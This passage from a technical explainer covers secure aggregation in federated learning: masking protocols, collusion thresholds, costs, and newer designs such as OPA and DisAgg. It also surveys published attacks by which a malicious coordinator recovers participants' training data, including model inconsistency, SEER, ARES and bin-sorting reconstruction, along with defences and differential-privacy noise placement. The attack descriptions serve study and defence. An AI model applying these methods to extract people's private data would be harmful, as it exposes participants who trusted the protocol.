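This repair can reveal a participant's number to the coordinator. Suppose participant 3 was merely slow. The coordinator gives up on it, collects the shares and works out the masks 55 and 80. Then the late message, 74, arrives. The coordinator adds 55 and 80 to it, gets 209, and so learns that participant 3's number was 9. A malicious coordinator could do this without a slow connection by falsely claiming that a participant had dropped out.

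Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask that it chooses alone, and shares the seed for this mask among the others too. If the private masks are 11, 20 and 62, the three messages become 1, 77 and 36, with a total of 14. When all three arrive, the survivors help the coordinator rebuild the private masks, whose sum is 93, and 14 − 93 gives 21 again. If participant 3's message arrives after the coordinator has rebuilt that participant's pairwise masks, the coordinator can remove them from 36 to get 71, which is the update of 9 plus the private mask of 62. It can't recover the update because it doesn't know the private mask.

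The protection depends on one rule. For any given participant, the others may reveal shares of the private seed or shares of the masking key, but never both. The full protocol then runs as follows:

1. Each participant creates its keys and sends the public ones to the coordinator, which forwards them to everyone.
2. Each participant picks a private seed, splits the seed and its masking key into shares, and sends every other participant one encrypted share of each through the coordinator.
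3. Each participant adds all its masks to its update and sends the result.
4. The coordinator announces whose updates arrived. The participants still present send it their shares of the private seeds for everyone on that list and their shares of the masking keys for everyone who dropped out before sending an update. With replies from at least t participants, the coordinator can remove all the remaining masks.

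### How many colluders the threshold allows

The threshold t determines how much collusion the protocol can withstand. Colluding participants already hold shares of everybody's secrets, so t of them could rebuild any participant's private seed and masking key. The updates stay hidden from an honest-but-curious coordinator as long as it has fewer than t colluders.

Raising t makes the protocol more vulnerable to dropouts, because at least t participants must stay to the end. *LightSecAgg* (2021) expresses this trade-off as a condition for N participants to tolerate D dropouts and T colluders, N − D > T. A group of 100 that wants to tolerate 30 dropouts can set t no higher than 70, which protects it against up to 69 colluders.

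Even then, the protocol guarantees only that the coordinator learns nothing beyond the sum. If 69 participants collude with the coordinator and only 70 updates arrive, it can subtract the 69 it knows and recover the last one. With c colluders, a sum contains at least t − c honest updates, so a cautious group would set t well above the number of colluders it expects.

A malicious coordinator has a further trick. It can tell some participants that a target's update arrived and others that the target dropped out, hoping to collect both kinds of share. In the version of the protocol for this threat, participants sign the list of survivors between steps 3 and 4, and they release shares only after seeing t signatures on the same list. To get two different lists accepted, the coordinator would need 2t signatures. With n participants and c colluders, the n − c honest ones sign once each and the colluders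 can sign both lists, which makes n + c signatures at most. The attack is therefore impossible if

2t > n + c

With 100 participants, a threshold of 67 protects against a malicious coordinator with up to 33 colluders, because twice the threshold (134) is more than the number of participants plus colluders (133). It also allows for 33 dropouts and ensures that every sum contains at least 34 honest updates. If the coordinator has no colluders, a threshold of 51 is enough. At a threshold of 67, an honest-but-curious coordinator would need 67 colluders to break the protocol, so assuming a malicious coordinator halves the number of colluders the group can withstand, from 66 to 33.

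This version also needs a trustworthy directory of participants' keys, without which the coordinator could impersonate everyone else in a participant's group. The proof covers only the summation. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a coordinator can get around even a perfect protocol by sending different models to different participants.

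### What the protocol costs

Participants need little extra communication when updates are long. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that in a group of 1,024, a participant whose update contains about a million 16-bit numbers sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as the bare update would require. Most of the increase comes from the modulus. The sum of 1,024 such numbers can take up 26 bits, so each masked number must also be 26 bits long, which alone gives a factor of 1.63. Keys and shares account for the rest, and they add more in larger groups. With 16,384 participants, the overall factor is 3.62 for the same update and 1.98 for one sixteen times as long.

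The coordinator's computing time is a bigger problem, especially when participants drop out. Bonawitz and colleagues measured it for updates of 100,000 numbers, using a single processor thread and the honest-but-curious version of the protocol:

| Participants | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.9 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

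For every participant who stays, the coordinator rebuilds one private mask. For every participant who drops out at the worst moment, it must rebuild the masks shared with every survivor. If 100 out of 1,000 drop out, it must rebuild 90,000 shared masks, each as long as the update. A large server could compute them in parallel, but the total work still grows with the square of the number of participants. In a group of 1,000, each participant needed only 1.7 seconds of computing. In a test across distant data centres with almost no dropouts, a group of that size finished in about 28 seconds.

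### Fewer masks, fewer messages

Bell and colleagues reduced the work in 2020 by having each participant share masks with only a small random set of neighbours. With N participants, the coordinator's workload then grows in proportion to N log N instead of N², according to Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues in *DISAGG* (2026). *Distributed Differential Privacy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that each participant's computing and communication grow only with the logarithm of N.

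In this design, a participant whose neighbours all collude has no protection. Bonawitz and colleagues had already considered using fewer masks but postponed it, because a malicious coordinator that knows who shares masks with whom could choose false dropouts that split the group into separate clusters, then learn a sum for each cluster. Bell and colleagues therefore guarantee somewhat less than the original protocol, namely that each honest update enters at most one sum, together with at least a fixed fraction of the other honest updates.

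Later protocols are mainly designed to reduce how often participants have to respond, since every exchange means waiting for slow phones and losing some of them. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) counts each one-way step separately and finds eight in the protocols of Bonawitz and of Bell. Flamingo, a 2023 protocol, needs seven, including its setup. It has a small random set of participants, called decryptors, remove the masks, and they have to store secrets from one round of training to the next.

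In OPA, an ordinary participant sends only one message, containing its masked update for the coordinator and encrypted shares of the mask's seed for a small temporary committee of other participants. OPA uses a special pseudorandom generator in which the masks made from several seeds add up to the mask made from the sum of the seeds. Multiplying each seed by 7 has the same property, though it would be insecure: seeds 2, 3 and 6 give masks of 14, 21 and 42, which add up to 77, or 7 times 11. The committee therefore only needs to help the coordinator rebuild the sum of the seeds. The coordinator can then subtract all the masks from the total at once. A participant who drops out before sending a message doesn't affect the calculation, because nobody else's mask depends on theirs.

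Single-message protocols are open to a residual attack. If the coordinator could get help summing two overlapping groups, it might learn that the sum for all three participants is 21 and the sum without participant 3 is 12, then subtract to find participant 3's update, 9. In OPA, each encrypted share is tied to one model and one round, so the committee can refuse to help twice. The scheme works if fewer than a third of the committee's members are corrupt or drop out, and one version is designed to handle malicious coordinators. With 1,000 participants, the coordinator's computation took 0.31 seconds.

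Willow, developed at about the same time by Bell-Clark and colleagues, also asks ordinary participants for a single message, whose length does not depend on the committee's size. The tradeoff is that the committee is fixed, has to store secrets and goes through a two-step setup. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou say it is unclear how to extend Willow to many rounds of training, though Willow competes with their own protocol.

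Mehmood and colleagues introduced DisAgg, a protocol that doesn't use masks. Each participant splits its update into shares and sends one to each member of a committee. Each member adds up the shares it receives and reports the total to the coordinator. The shares are points on a straight line that starts at the participant's number. Adding these lines gives another straight line, which starts at the sum of the numbers. Suppose participants with the numbers 5, 7 and 9 choose slopes of 10, 20 and 30. The first committee member receives the points one step along each line, which are 15, 27 and 39, and reports 81. The second receives the points two steps along, which are 25, 47 and 69, and reports 141. The totals rise by 60 per step, so the coordinator subtracts 60 from 81 to get 21, the sum of the three numbers.

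Mehmood and colleagues report that DisAgg is 4.6 times as fast as OPA for 100,000 participants on 5G connections, with updates of 100,000 numbers. For a million participants and updates of a million numbers, their timing model predicts that DisAgg would be 25 times as fast, but they have not tested this. DisAgg puts a heavy load on committee members, because each one receives a share from every participant. Even if the shares were a hundredth as long as the updates, a phone on the committee in the smaller case would have to download 100 million numbers. DisAgg also assumes an honest-but-curious coordinator. Because the coordinator chooses the committee, a malicious coordinator could fill it with colluders and read every update.

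Homomorphic encryption is another way for a coordinator to add up updates that it cannot read.

### How much secret randomness does collusion require?

Protocols that expand short seeds are safe only against attackers with limited computing power. Information theorists study what perfect secrecy requires against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Each participant then needs a secret key at least as long as its update, but the keys need not all be independent. In *Optimal Rate Region for Multi-server Secure Aggregation with User Collusion*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived the minimum amount of independent randomness for U coordinating servers with V participants each, when up to T participants collude with a server. For every number in an update, the whole system needs U + V + T − 2 independent random numbers, or UV − 1 if that is smaller. Ten servers with ten participants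 each therefore need 18 without collusion, 38 with 20 colluders and never more than 99. *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (2026) allows some participants to need more protection than others. In most cases the minimum then depends on the largest number of updates that need protecting at once under the worst collusion. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (2026) and *Optimal Key Rates for Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion* (2025) derive similar minimums for groups with no coordinator. When participants can drop out, perfect secrecy is possible only if those who remain outnumber the colluders, according to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*. The unmasking messages become longer as collusion approaches that limit.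 The multi-server and dropout results assume that a trusted party hands out the keys beforehand, which is a demanding assumption for a group that does not trust its coordinator.

### What the sum still reveals

Even a perfect protocol gives the coordinator the sum, which depends on everyone's data. Under FedSGD, it equals the sum of the gradients over all the participants' examples, as if they formed one large batch. One hundred participants with 64 recordings each produce a batch of 6,400, far larger than any that exact attacks on honest updates have recovered. But five participants with 20 photographs each produce a batch of only 100, which peeling could largely recover from a suitable network. The coordinator would then have the photographs without knowing whose they were. Bonawitz and colleagues describe the same benefit for a keyboard model, from which the coordinator might learn that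 somebody in the group had typed a certain word, but not who.

Many researchers nevertheless assumed that a sum over dozens of participants hides each of them well. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) treated the other participants' updates as a mask and bounded the information that the sum contains about one participant. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, objected that nobody can compute that bound and tested the protection with an attack.

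In a test by Ngo and colleagues, the coordinator has two candidate updates and must decide from a single sum which one a participant sent. It first simulates the training 25,000 times to learn how updates usually vary. It then subtracts each candidate from the sum and checks which remainder looks more like a typical total of the other updates. The test used two small models, one trained on census records, with 210 parameters, and one on handwritten digits, with 7,850. The round had between 60 and 90 participants. For the census model, the coordinator could keep its error rate as low as 0.5% whichever candidate was sent, and it did even better on the digits. Going from 60 participants to 90 barely improved the protection.

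The other updates hide any single number in the list fairly well, but the coordinator can combine weak clues from all the numbers. Ngo and colleagues measure how easily it can tell the candidates apart by a distance Δ, in units of the random variation in the other updates. Under simplifying assumptions, the worst pair of candidates satisfies

Δ ≥ 2√(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other participants. Good privacy needs a Δ well below 1. With 89 others, the bound is 3.1 for the census model and 18.8 for the digits. Bringing it down to 0.2 for the digit model would take 785,000 participants, and 7,850 parameters is tiny by current standards. Aggregating the model in smaller pieces does not help, since the coordinator can put the clues from all the pieces together.

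This result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not mean a coordinator can easily pick out ordinary participants. Ngo and colleagues searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair easiest to tell apart. A real coordinator would also need to have the right candidates already, which means knowing or guessing most of the participant's data. On the other hand, Ngo and colleagues gave the coordinator only one sum, from the first round of training, and a coordinator normally sees many.

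Repeated sums can expose individual updates completely. Suppose the participants with the numbers 5, 7 and 9 take part two at a time, and the coordinator sees sums of 12, 14 and 16. If it knows who was present each time, it can add the first two sums and subtract the third, which leaves 10, twice the first participant's number. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, carried out this attack without attendance lists. They write the observed sums as

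S = P·G

where each row of G is one participant's update and P is a table of ones and zeros recording who took part in which round. The coordinator sees only S. But each participant's attendance record, a column of P, has to be some combination of the columns of S, and very few lists of ones and zeros are. To narrow the search further, Lam and colleagues use the statistics that companies collect to check that training does not drain people's batteries, such as how often a device trained in each block of ten rounds.

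With artificial updates that stayed the same in every round, the attack recovered the attendance of all 1,024 participants exactly. It also worked on FedAvg, where an update varies from round to round even if the starting model stays the same. With 100 participants and 200 rounds on a small image network, it reconstructed the whole attendance table in most settings. It did worst when participants took a single pass over a changing selection of their data, recovering only 6% of the table in one such case.

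Separating the updates makes gradient inversion possible again. Lam and colleagues scored reconstructed images by their signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. When each participant had one image, reconstructions scored 36.5 from a single participant's gradient, 18.8 from the sum of two and 6.1 from the sum of 32. After separation, the coordinator had each participant's exact gradient and could reconstruct everyone's images at the single-participant quality.

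The attack works only if the coordinator keeps the model fixed for many rounds, so that each participant keeps sending roughly the same update. This goes beyond what an honest but curious coordinator would do, and participants who compared successive models would notice it. Attendance also has to vary. Phones that take part only once give the coordinator nothing to compare, and hospitals that take part in every round always produce the same combination. The risk arises when participants attend some rounds and miss others. If one hospital misses a round, for instance, the coordinator can subtract the sum without it from the sum with it. Because the hospitals are known by name, the coordinator would not have to reconstruct their attendance. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a more modest attack, which infers properties of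 one participant's data from the sums without first recovering its update.

A medical example gives some idea of how much aggregation helps. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) analysed gene activity in the blood cells of 261 people, 162 of them with lupus. Each site computes a compact summary of the main patterns in its patients' data, and the coordinator merges the summaries. An attacker guesses whether someone was among the patients by checking how closely the person's profile fits the patterns. The probability that this attack ranks a random member above a random outsider was 0.906 when the coordinator saw each site's summary, and 0.609 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.68) when it saw only the merged result. Random guessing would give 0.5.

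Aggregation benefited small sites much more than large ones. Without it, the attack scored 0.98 when each site had 20 patients but only 0.61 when each had 130, which is no worse than with aggregation. A classifier could still predict people's ancestry from the merged result with a score of 0.81 and their sex with 0.65. Faes and colleagues simulated the effect of secure aggregation without running a protocol, and they attacked only the final merged patterns. A real coordinator would first see the sum from which it computes those patterns, and that sum contains more information. Faes and colleagues describe 0.609 as the result of one standard attack, not as an upper limit.

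Participants can limit what the sum reveals by each adding a share of noise to their update before masking it, so that the combined noise provides differential privacy. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) uses this approach, called distributed differential privacy.

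## What can a coordinator do if it breaks the rules?

A participant computes its update by running the coordinator's model on its own data. The coordinator can therefore choose model parameters that make the update reveal more about that data. Secure aggregation does not stop the coordinator from choosing such parameters, because participants mask their updates only after computing them.

The coordinator can attack without spoiling the training by sending altered parameters to a few participants in a few rounds and training the real model on everyone else's updates (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021, *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*).

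### Making single examples stand out

If only one example activates a neuron, the neuron leaks that example exactly. Such neurons are rare in an ordinary network, but Boenisch and colleagues make them common by changing the weights of the first layer. In each neuron, they make a random half of the weights negative and the other half positive, with the positive ones slightly smaller in magnitude. For inputs between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is then usually negative, so the neuron outputs zero. Only an unusual example activates it, and because each neuron has its own random pattern of weights, different neurons isolate different examples.

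With ImageNet photographs in batches of 100, the share of active neurons that isolated a single example rose from 4.4% to 51.4%. A layer of 1,000 neurons leaked the following shares of each batch exactly:

| Data | Ordinary random weights | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 22% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 26% | 54% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6% | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25% | 65% |

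On ImageNet, the recovery rate rose to 58% with 3,000 neurons and fell to 29% with 1,000 neurons and a batch of 200. Local training steps gave little protection in fully connected networks. When participants each held 50 CIFAR-10 images, the attack recovered 58% of them after one pass over the data and 62% after five. Averaging gradients helped much more, and combining those of 20 MNIST batches cut the rate from 54% to 2%.

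Peeling has since recovered larger shares of photograph batches without altering anything, so these weights now give a coordinator little advantage on photographs. Other alterations separate the examples more systematically.

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer to the model, and *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) explains how that layer sorts a batch. All its neurons measure the same property of an image, such as brightness, but each has a different threshold. Suppose one neuron responds to images brighter than 0.4 and the next to images brighter than 0.5. Both respond to everything above 0.5, so subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's cancels those images and leaves only the ones between 0.4 and 0.5. If only one image is in that range, the coordinator can recover it by the usual division. The subtraction works only if each image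 contributes equally to both neurons, which the coordinator can arrange through the weights of the following layer.

The thresholds divide the batch into bins, and the attack recovers each image that has a bin to itself. If 100 images fall at random into 100 equally likely bins, each has a 37% chance of being alone. With 400 bins the chance is 78%, so the added layer needs to be several times larger than the batch. The coordinator also needs a rough idea of how brightness varies in the participants' data. Fowl and colleagues report that the method recovers exact copies from large batches on which earlier attacks failed.

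In 2022, Wen and colleagues introduced a third approach, gradient magnification, which alters the model's last layer to increase one example's contribution to the gradient and shrink all the others. In the earlier case with two sensor readings, the examples (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1) had c values of −0.3 and −0.1, and division gave the blend (0.35, 0.40). If the altered model reduces the second c to −0.001, division gives (0.202, 0.499), which is almost exactly the first example. Because the batch's gradient is now close to that of a single example, the coordinator can use an ordinary search-based attack to recover that example, even on a convolutional network. It can recover only one example per batch.

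### What participants can check

Participants can inspect a model before they train it, and an extra fully connected layer at the front of an image network is easy to spot. A coordinator can instead set the convolutional layers to pass the image unchanged to a fully connected layer deeper in the network, as Boenisch and colleagues do. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) object in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that this requires altering 98% of the weights in ResNet18, a common image network. It also leaves filters with a single non-zero entry, which participants can search for. In realistic networks, the layers that shrink the image would also destroy much of its detail.

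Gradient magnification shows up in the gradients. The coordinator sees only their total, but a participant can compute the gradient of each example separately. Garov and colleagues suggest calculating this ratio for every layer and taking the highest value:

size of the largest single gradient ÷ total size of all the others

If four examples have gradients of sizes 10, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio of the largest to the sum of the others is 3.3. If all four are the same size, it is 0.33. A participant that finds an unusually high ratio can skip the round.

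The ratio is infinite in the original form of gradient magnification because the other examples contribute nothing. Garov and colleagues tried weaker versions to see whether any would escape notice. On 100 batches of 128 small photographs, the strongest version recovered an image from 77 batches, but participants would have missed the attack in only 4 of those. The weakest recovered an image from 8 batches, and participants would have missed the attack in 1 of them. A model from an honest coordinator occasionally fails the check too, for example when it is overfitted. Garov and colleagues consider this useful because such a model exposes the dominant example whatever the coordinator intended.

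They conclude that participants can detect all the earlier attacks. This conclusion is convincing for image networks but less so for models of tabular data, which often begin with a fully connected layer. Boenisch and colleagues' weights need no architecture changes or pass-through filters in such models. In the ImageNet and film-review tests, the weights' overall distribution was also almost the same as that of random weights. The gradient check would probably miss them too, because each neuron isolates a different example and none dominates the layer.

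### Hiding the isolation from participants

Garov and colleagues also built an attack, SEER, that gets past both checks. The coordinator chooses a property that usually only one image in a batch will have, such as being the brightest. It then uses its own images to train the model together with a secret decoder, until the decoder can cancel the gradients of all the other images and rebuild the image with that property from what remains.

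The decoder first combines the entries of the update using fixed secret weights. Suppose an update has two entries, and the decoder doubles the first and subtracts the second. Two ordinary images have gradients of (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the brightest image has (3, 1). The participant sends the total, (6, 7), and the decoder computes 2 × 6 − 7 = 5. The ordinary images each contribute 0 and the brightest contributes 5, so the decoder has isolated the brightest image's contribution. The participant sees three gradients of similar size and has no reason to be suspicious, since it does not know the decoder's weights.

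SEER recovered a good copy of one image from 88% of CIFAR-10 batches and 99% of CIFAR-100 batches, each with 512 images, and from 82% of ImageNet batches of 64. The coordinator does not need data like the participants' own. After training on photographs of everyday objects, SEER recovered an image from 98% of batches of skin photographs. In 100 test batches, every successful attack passed the checks.

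Secure aggregation weakened SEER but did not stop it. With four or eight participants and up to 512 images in total, SEER recovered an image from 41 to 53% of the sums. All participants received the same model in these tests, so comparing models would not have exposed the attack.

SEER has practical limits. Preparing a model for small photographs took up to a week on a high-end graphics card, and the ImageNet model took two weeks. The secure aggregation tests were also far smaller than a typical round with phones. The training objective does not reward correct classification, so a participant who tried the model on its own data might notice that it performs badly. That would raise little suspicion in the first round, when a model from an honest coordinator performs badly too. Garov and colleagues see no clear way to detect SEER at present.

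### Turning the sum into one person's update

A coordinator that can send different models to different participants has a much simpler way around secure aggregation. Pasquini and colleagues call this "model inconsistency". The coordinator sends the real model to its target and a disabled model to everyone else. The disabled model's neurons output zero for every input. Small changes to their weights don't change the loss, so the gradient is zero whatever data the participant holds.

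In the earlier secure aggregation example, three participants held the numbers 5, 7 and 9, and the coordinator learned only the sum, 21. If participants 2 and 3 train on the disabled model, their numbers become 0 and the sum is 5, which is participant 1's update. Every cryptographic step still runs correctly, including the cancelling of the masks. With FedAvg, the other participants return the disabled model unchanged, so the coordinator can subtract these known copies from the total. It can then apply any gradient inversion attack to the target's update, as if secure aggregation were not in use.

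Better cryptography cannot fix this. Cryptographers prove an aggregation protocol secure by comparing it with an ideal in which a trusted party collects the inputs and announces only their sum. If the inputs were 5, 0 and 0, even that trusted party would announce 5, which is one participant's exact input. The proof also assumes that the coordinator cannot tamper with honest participants' inputs, but in federated learning it can, because it supplies the parameters from which they compute those inputs.

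The attack works as well with a million participants as with three, and the coordinator needs no accomplices or knowledge of the data. It takes one round per target, and the coordinator can alternate attack rounds with honest training.

Participants who receive the disabled model can easily notice that their gradients are all zero. If they all withdraw, too few participants remain to reach the protocol's threshold, so the coordinator cannot unmask the target's update. The target cannot protect itself, because its model looks normal. A coordinator can make the attack less obvious by sending the target an untrained model, which produces large gradients, and the others a well-trained model, which produces small ones. The sum of all the updates is then a noisy copy of the target's update.

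### Detecting a single fact

Pasquini and colleagues also describe a version that leaves almost no trace. It tests whether the target's batch contains a specific item, such as a photograph. The coordinator chooses a few of the network's parameters (in their tests, two of fewer than 300,000) and trains the target's copy so that these receive a non-zero gradient only if the photograph is in the batch. It disables the same parameters in everyone else's copy. The other entries in the sum combine everyone's contributions as usual, but the entries for the chosen parameters come from the target alone, and the coordinator checks whether they are zero.

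The tests used three image collections and 50 target photographs in each setting. The detector never missed a target photograph that was present. It sometimes mistook a similar image for the target, and larger batches were more likely to contain such an image. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst setting. The coordinator needed other images of the same general kind to train the detector, but they did not have to come from the target's collection.

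The coordinator can instead train the detector to respond to a whole category, such as red cars. With wearables, the coordinator might look for one person's recording or for an unusually slow gait. Participants could not reliably detect this from their gradients, since honest training also produces many zeros, especially in its later stages.

### Making sure everyone trains the same model

The more reliable defence is to prevent the coordinator from sending different models. Pasquini and colleagues propose two ways of doing this.

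The simpler defense is for participants to compare the parameters they received. Each participant computes a short fingerprint of its parameters, signs it and sends it to the others through the coordinator. The signatures stop the coordinator from replacing the fingerprints. Any participant that sees a fingerprint different from its own leaves the round. The extra exchange of messages is a burden when participants are phones that may go offline at any moment, but it can sometimes be combined with the setup of secure aggregation.

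Their other proposal needs no extra messages. Each pair of participants computes its masks from both their shared seed and the model's parameters, so the masks cancel only if both received the same model. Suppose the coordinator tries to isolate participant 1's number, 5, by sending participants 2 and 3 a different model that makes their numbers 0. Participant 1 adds masks of 30 and 55. Because participants 2 and 3 have a different model, they subtract, say, 64 and 13 instead of 30 and 55. The total is 5 + 30 + 55 − 64 − 13 = 13, and the coordinator cannot recover the 5 because it does not know the masks. Pasquini and colleagues say the method also works in protocols that tolerate dropouts.

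Both methods rely on a trustworthy directory of participants' keys, as secure aggregation itself does when the coordinator is malicious. They do not suit asynchronous training, in which the coordinator deliberately combines updates computed on different versions of the model. In 2022, Pasquini and colleagues considered finding an efficient solution without these restrictions an open problem.

Neither method stops a coordinator from sending everyone the same harmful model, so participants need to inspect the model as well as compare their copies.

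### Exact recovery without changing the architecture

Two attacks from 2026 assume a malicious coordinator that can change a model's parameters but not its architecture. Neither requires the coordinator to have sample data from the participants.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, deal with networks in which the fully connected layers come after convolutional ones. Like Fowl and colleagues, they sort a batch into bins, but they use a layer that the network already has. This gives them the values that each image produced inside the network, from which they have to reconstruct the image. Many images could produce the same values, so they choose the one they can describe with the fewest frequency components, because natural images compress well in this form.

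Tests of the ARES attack score reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, and Garov and colleagues count any score above 19 as good. On a four-layer convolutional network, ARES averaged 90.7 for ImageNet batches of 64 and 41.6 for batches of 256. The attack of Fowl and colleagues, adapted to leave the architecture unchanged, scored about 15 at both batch sizes. ARES still scored above 50 in tests with secure aggregation across ten participants, each holding 32 or 64 images.

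Two existing checks should catch much of this. The result under secure aggregation depends on sending each participant a different model, so either of Pasquini and colleagues' methods would prevent it. ARES also sets the convolutional layers after the first to pass their input through unchanged, which produces the single-entry filters that Garov and colleagues look for. Gong and colleagues tested ARES against five kinds of defence, including added noise and compression, but none involved inspecting the weights.

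*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with tabular data. An attacker can usually tell whether a reconstructed photograph is real by looking at it, but a false row of blood-test results may look as plausible as a true one. The paper's attack can certify which of its reconstructions are correct. The coordinator needs to know only the range of each value, such as the lowest and highest possible heart rate.

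The attack also sorts records into bins by thresholds, and it divides the bins more finely each round. Between rounds, the coordinator randomly changes the weights of the last layer, which changes how strongly each record contributes and therefore changes the blend in a bin that holds two records. With c values of −0.3 and −0.1, the two example readings gave a blend of (0.35, 0.40). If the values become −0.1 and −0.3, the blend is (0.65, 0.20). If a bin holds only one record, the result is the same both times. In the full method, the coordinator tests whether it can reproduce the contents of an old bin by rescaling the contents of the smaller bins inside it. Under the method's assumptions, this is practically impossible if any of the smaller bins still contains a blend.

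With 1,000 neurons and one participant's 2,048 census records, the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, certified them all by round 12, and produced no false records. The same group's 2025 attack needed 20 rounds even in its most favourable setting. After four rounds, it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

Small numerical errors prevented the new attack from recovering everything from HARUS, the smartphone activity data. The attack was also less successful against FedAvg. After 30 rounds, it recovered between 25% and 84% of a participant's 1,024 census records, depending on the batch size and the number of passes, and it produced some false records in every setting.

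The attack by Diana and colleagues needs several rounds of training on the same data. A hospital that uses the same records every time would provide enough rounds, but a phone that trains once would not. Diana and colleagues also assume that participants train on whatever model they receive without checking it. A check could detect the attack, because every neuron in the model's first layer has the same weights. Boenisch and colleagues had already criticised the layer that Fowl and colleagues add to the model for this conspicuous pattern. The layer that ARES uses for sorting has it too.

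Hospitals could not detect the attack on tabular data by comparing models if they all received the same altered one. Under FedSGD, the summed gradients from 20 clinics with 100 records each act as the gradient of one batch of 2,000, so in principle the coordinator could recover the records. Diana and colleagues did not test this. They ran their attack with 64-bit numbers, and the rounding that secure aggregation requires might disrupt it.

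## How much noise protects a participant, and who should add it?

The attacks described so far work because an update, or a sum of updates, depends on the training examples in a predictable way. Random noise obscures that dependence, and differential privacy measures by how much. Its guarantee covers every attack, including ones not yet invented.

Let M be a training method that uses randomness, and let D and D′ be two collections of data that are identical except that one of them also includes a certain person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

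P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how much more or less likely any result can become because one person took part, and δ is a small allowance for results that break this limit. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a clinic used a certain person's recordings to train its model. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, nothing in the output can raise the attacker's confidence above 52%. The limit rises to 73% when ε is 1 and to 98% when ε is 4, which is almost no protection. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) write in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that meaningful protection against membership inference requires an ε of about 1 and a δ no larger than one divided by the number of training examples.

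An attacker cannot weaken the guarantee by doing further computation on the output. The guarantee weakens with each additional output, however, so a participant who joins 100 rounds needs more noise in each round than one who joins a single round.

### Clipping before adding noise

Noise can hide a person's influence only if that influence has a limit. Differentially private training therefore "clips" each update u to a maximum length C:

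clip(u) = u / max(1, ‖u‖/C)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With C = 1, the update (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while an update of length 0.5 stays the same. Adding or removing one participant therefore changes the sum of the updates by at most C. Normal (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ is then added to every number in the sum. A lower C requires less noise but distorts large updates more.

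Hayes and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the result, which in this notation is

ε ≈ q · √(T · ln(1/δ)) · C/σ

where T is the number of training steps and q is the chance that a given person's data enters any one of them. Doubling the noise halves ε, and training for four times as long doubles it.

The protection also depends on whether the method clips whole updates or single examples. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a participant clips the gradient of each example, averages over a batch of B examples and adds noise in proportion to C/B, so the noise shrinks as the batch grows. This is enough to hide one example, but it may not hide a wearer who contributes 300 similar recordings, because together they still show how that person walks. It suits a hospital better, provided that each example comes from a different patient.

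### Three places to add the noise

Central noise does nothing against the coordinator itself, which has already received the updates, or at least their exact sum, before it adds anything.

Participants can instead add the noise themselves, either in full (local) or in small shares that secure aggregation combines (distributed).

Suppose a sum over 1,000 participants needs noise with standard deviation σ. When people add independent noise, the variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of people. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, which gives the following amounts:

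| Form | Noise on each update | Noise in the sum | What the coordinator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | σ | Bare updates, or their exact sum |
| Local | σ | 31.6σ | Updates with full noise |
| Distributed | 0.032σ | σ | The noisy sum |

If each of 1,000 participants holds a value between −1 and 1 and σ is 5, the average has a typical error of 0.005 with central or distributed noise and 0.16 with local noise. Local noise would need a million participants to reach an error of 0.005. With distributed noise, however, the noise on each update has a standard deviation of only 0.16, so the updates are almost unprotected if secure aggregation fails.

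The distributed calculation also assumes that all 1,000 participants add their shares and keep them secret. Colluders can tell the coordinator what noise they added, or add none. If only h participants are sure to be honest, their shares alone must add up to σ, so every participant has to add

σ/√h

If only 500 participants are assumed to be honest, each one's share rises to 0.045σ, and the total is 1.4σ if everyone is in fact honest. If only 100 are assumed to be honest, the share is 0.1σ and the corresponding total is 3.2σ. A participant who trusts nobody else has to add the full σ, which is local differential privacy. A coordinator that fills the round with sybils can therefore remove most of the noise.

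When participants drop out, their noise is lost. If 30% leave, the remaining noise is 0.84σ and ε rises by about a fifth. The coordinator can replace the lost noise, but this protects participants' data only from the model's users, not from the coordinator.

Participants are better protected against a coordinator that tampers with the model if they add the noise themselves. Clipping limits an update's length whatever model produced it, so local noise keeps its privacy guarantee even if the parameters are malicious. Distributed noise helps against the attack in which the coordinator sends a disabled model to everyone except the target. Honest participants still add their noise, so the target's update has noise of scale σ when it reaches the coordinator.

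### Noise in whole numbers

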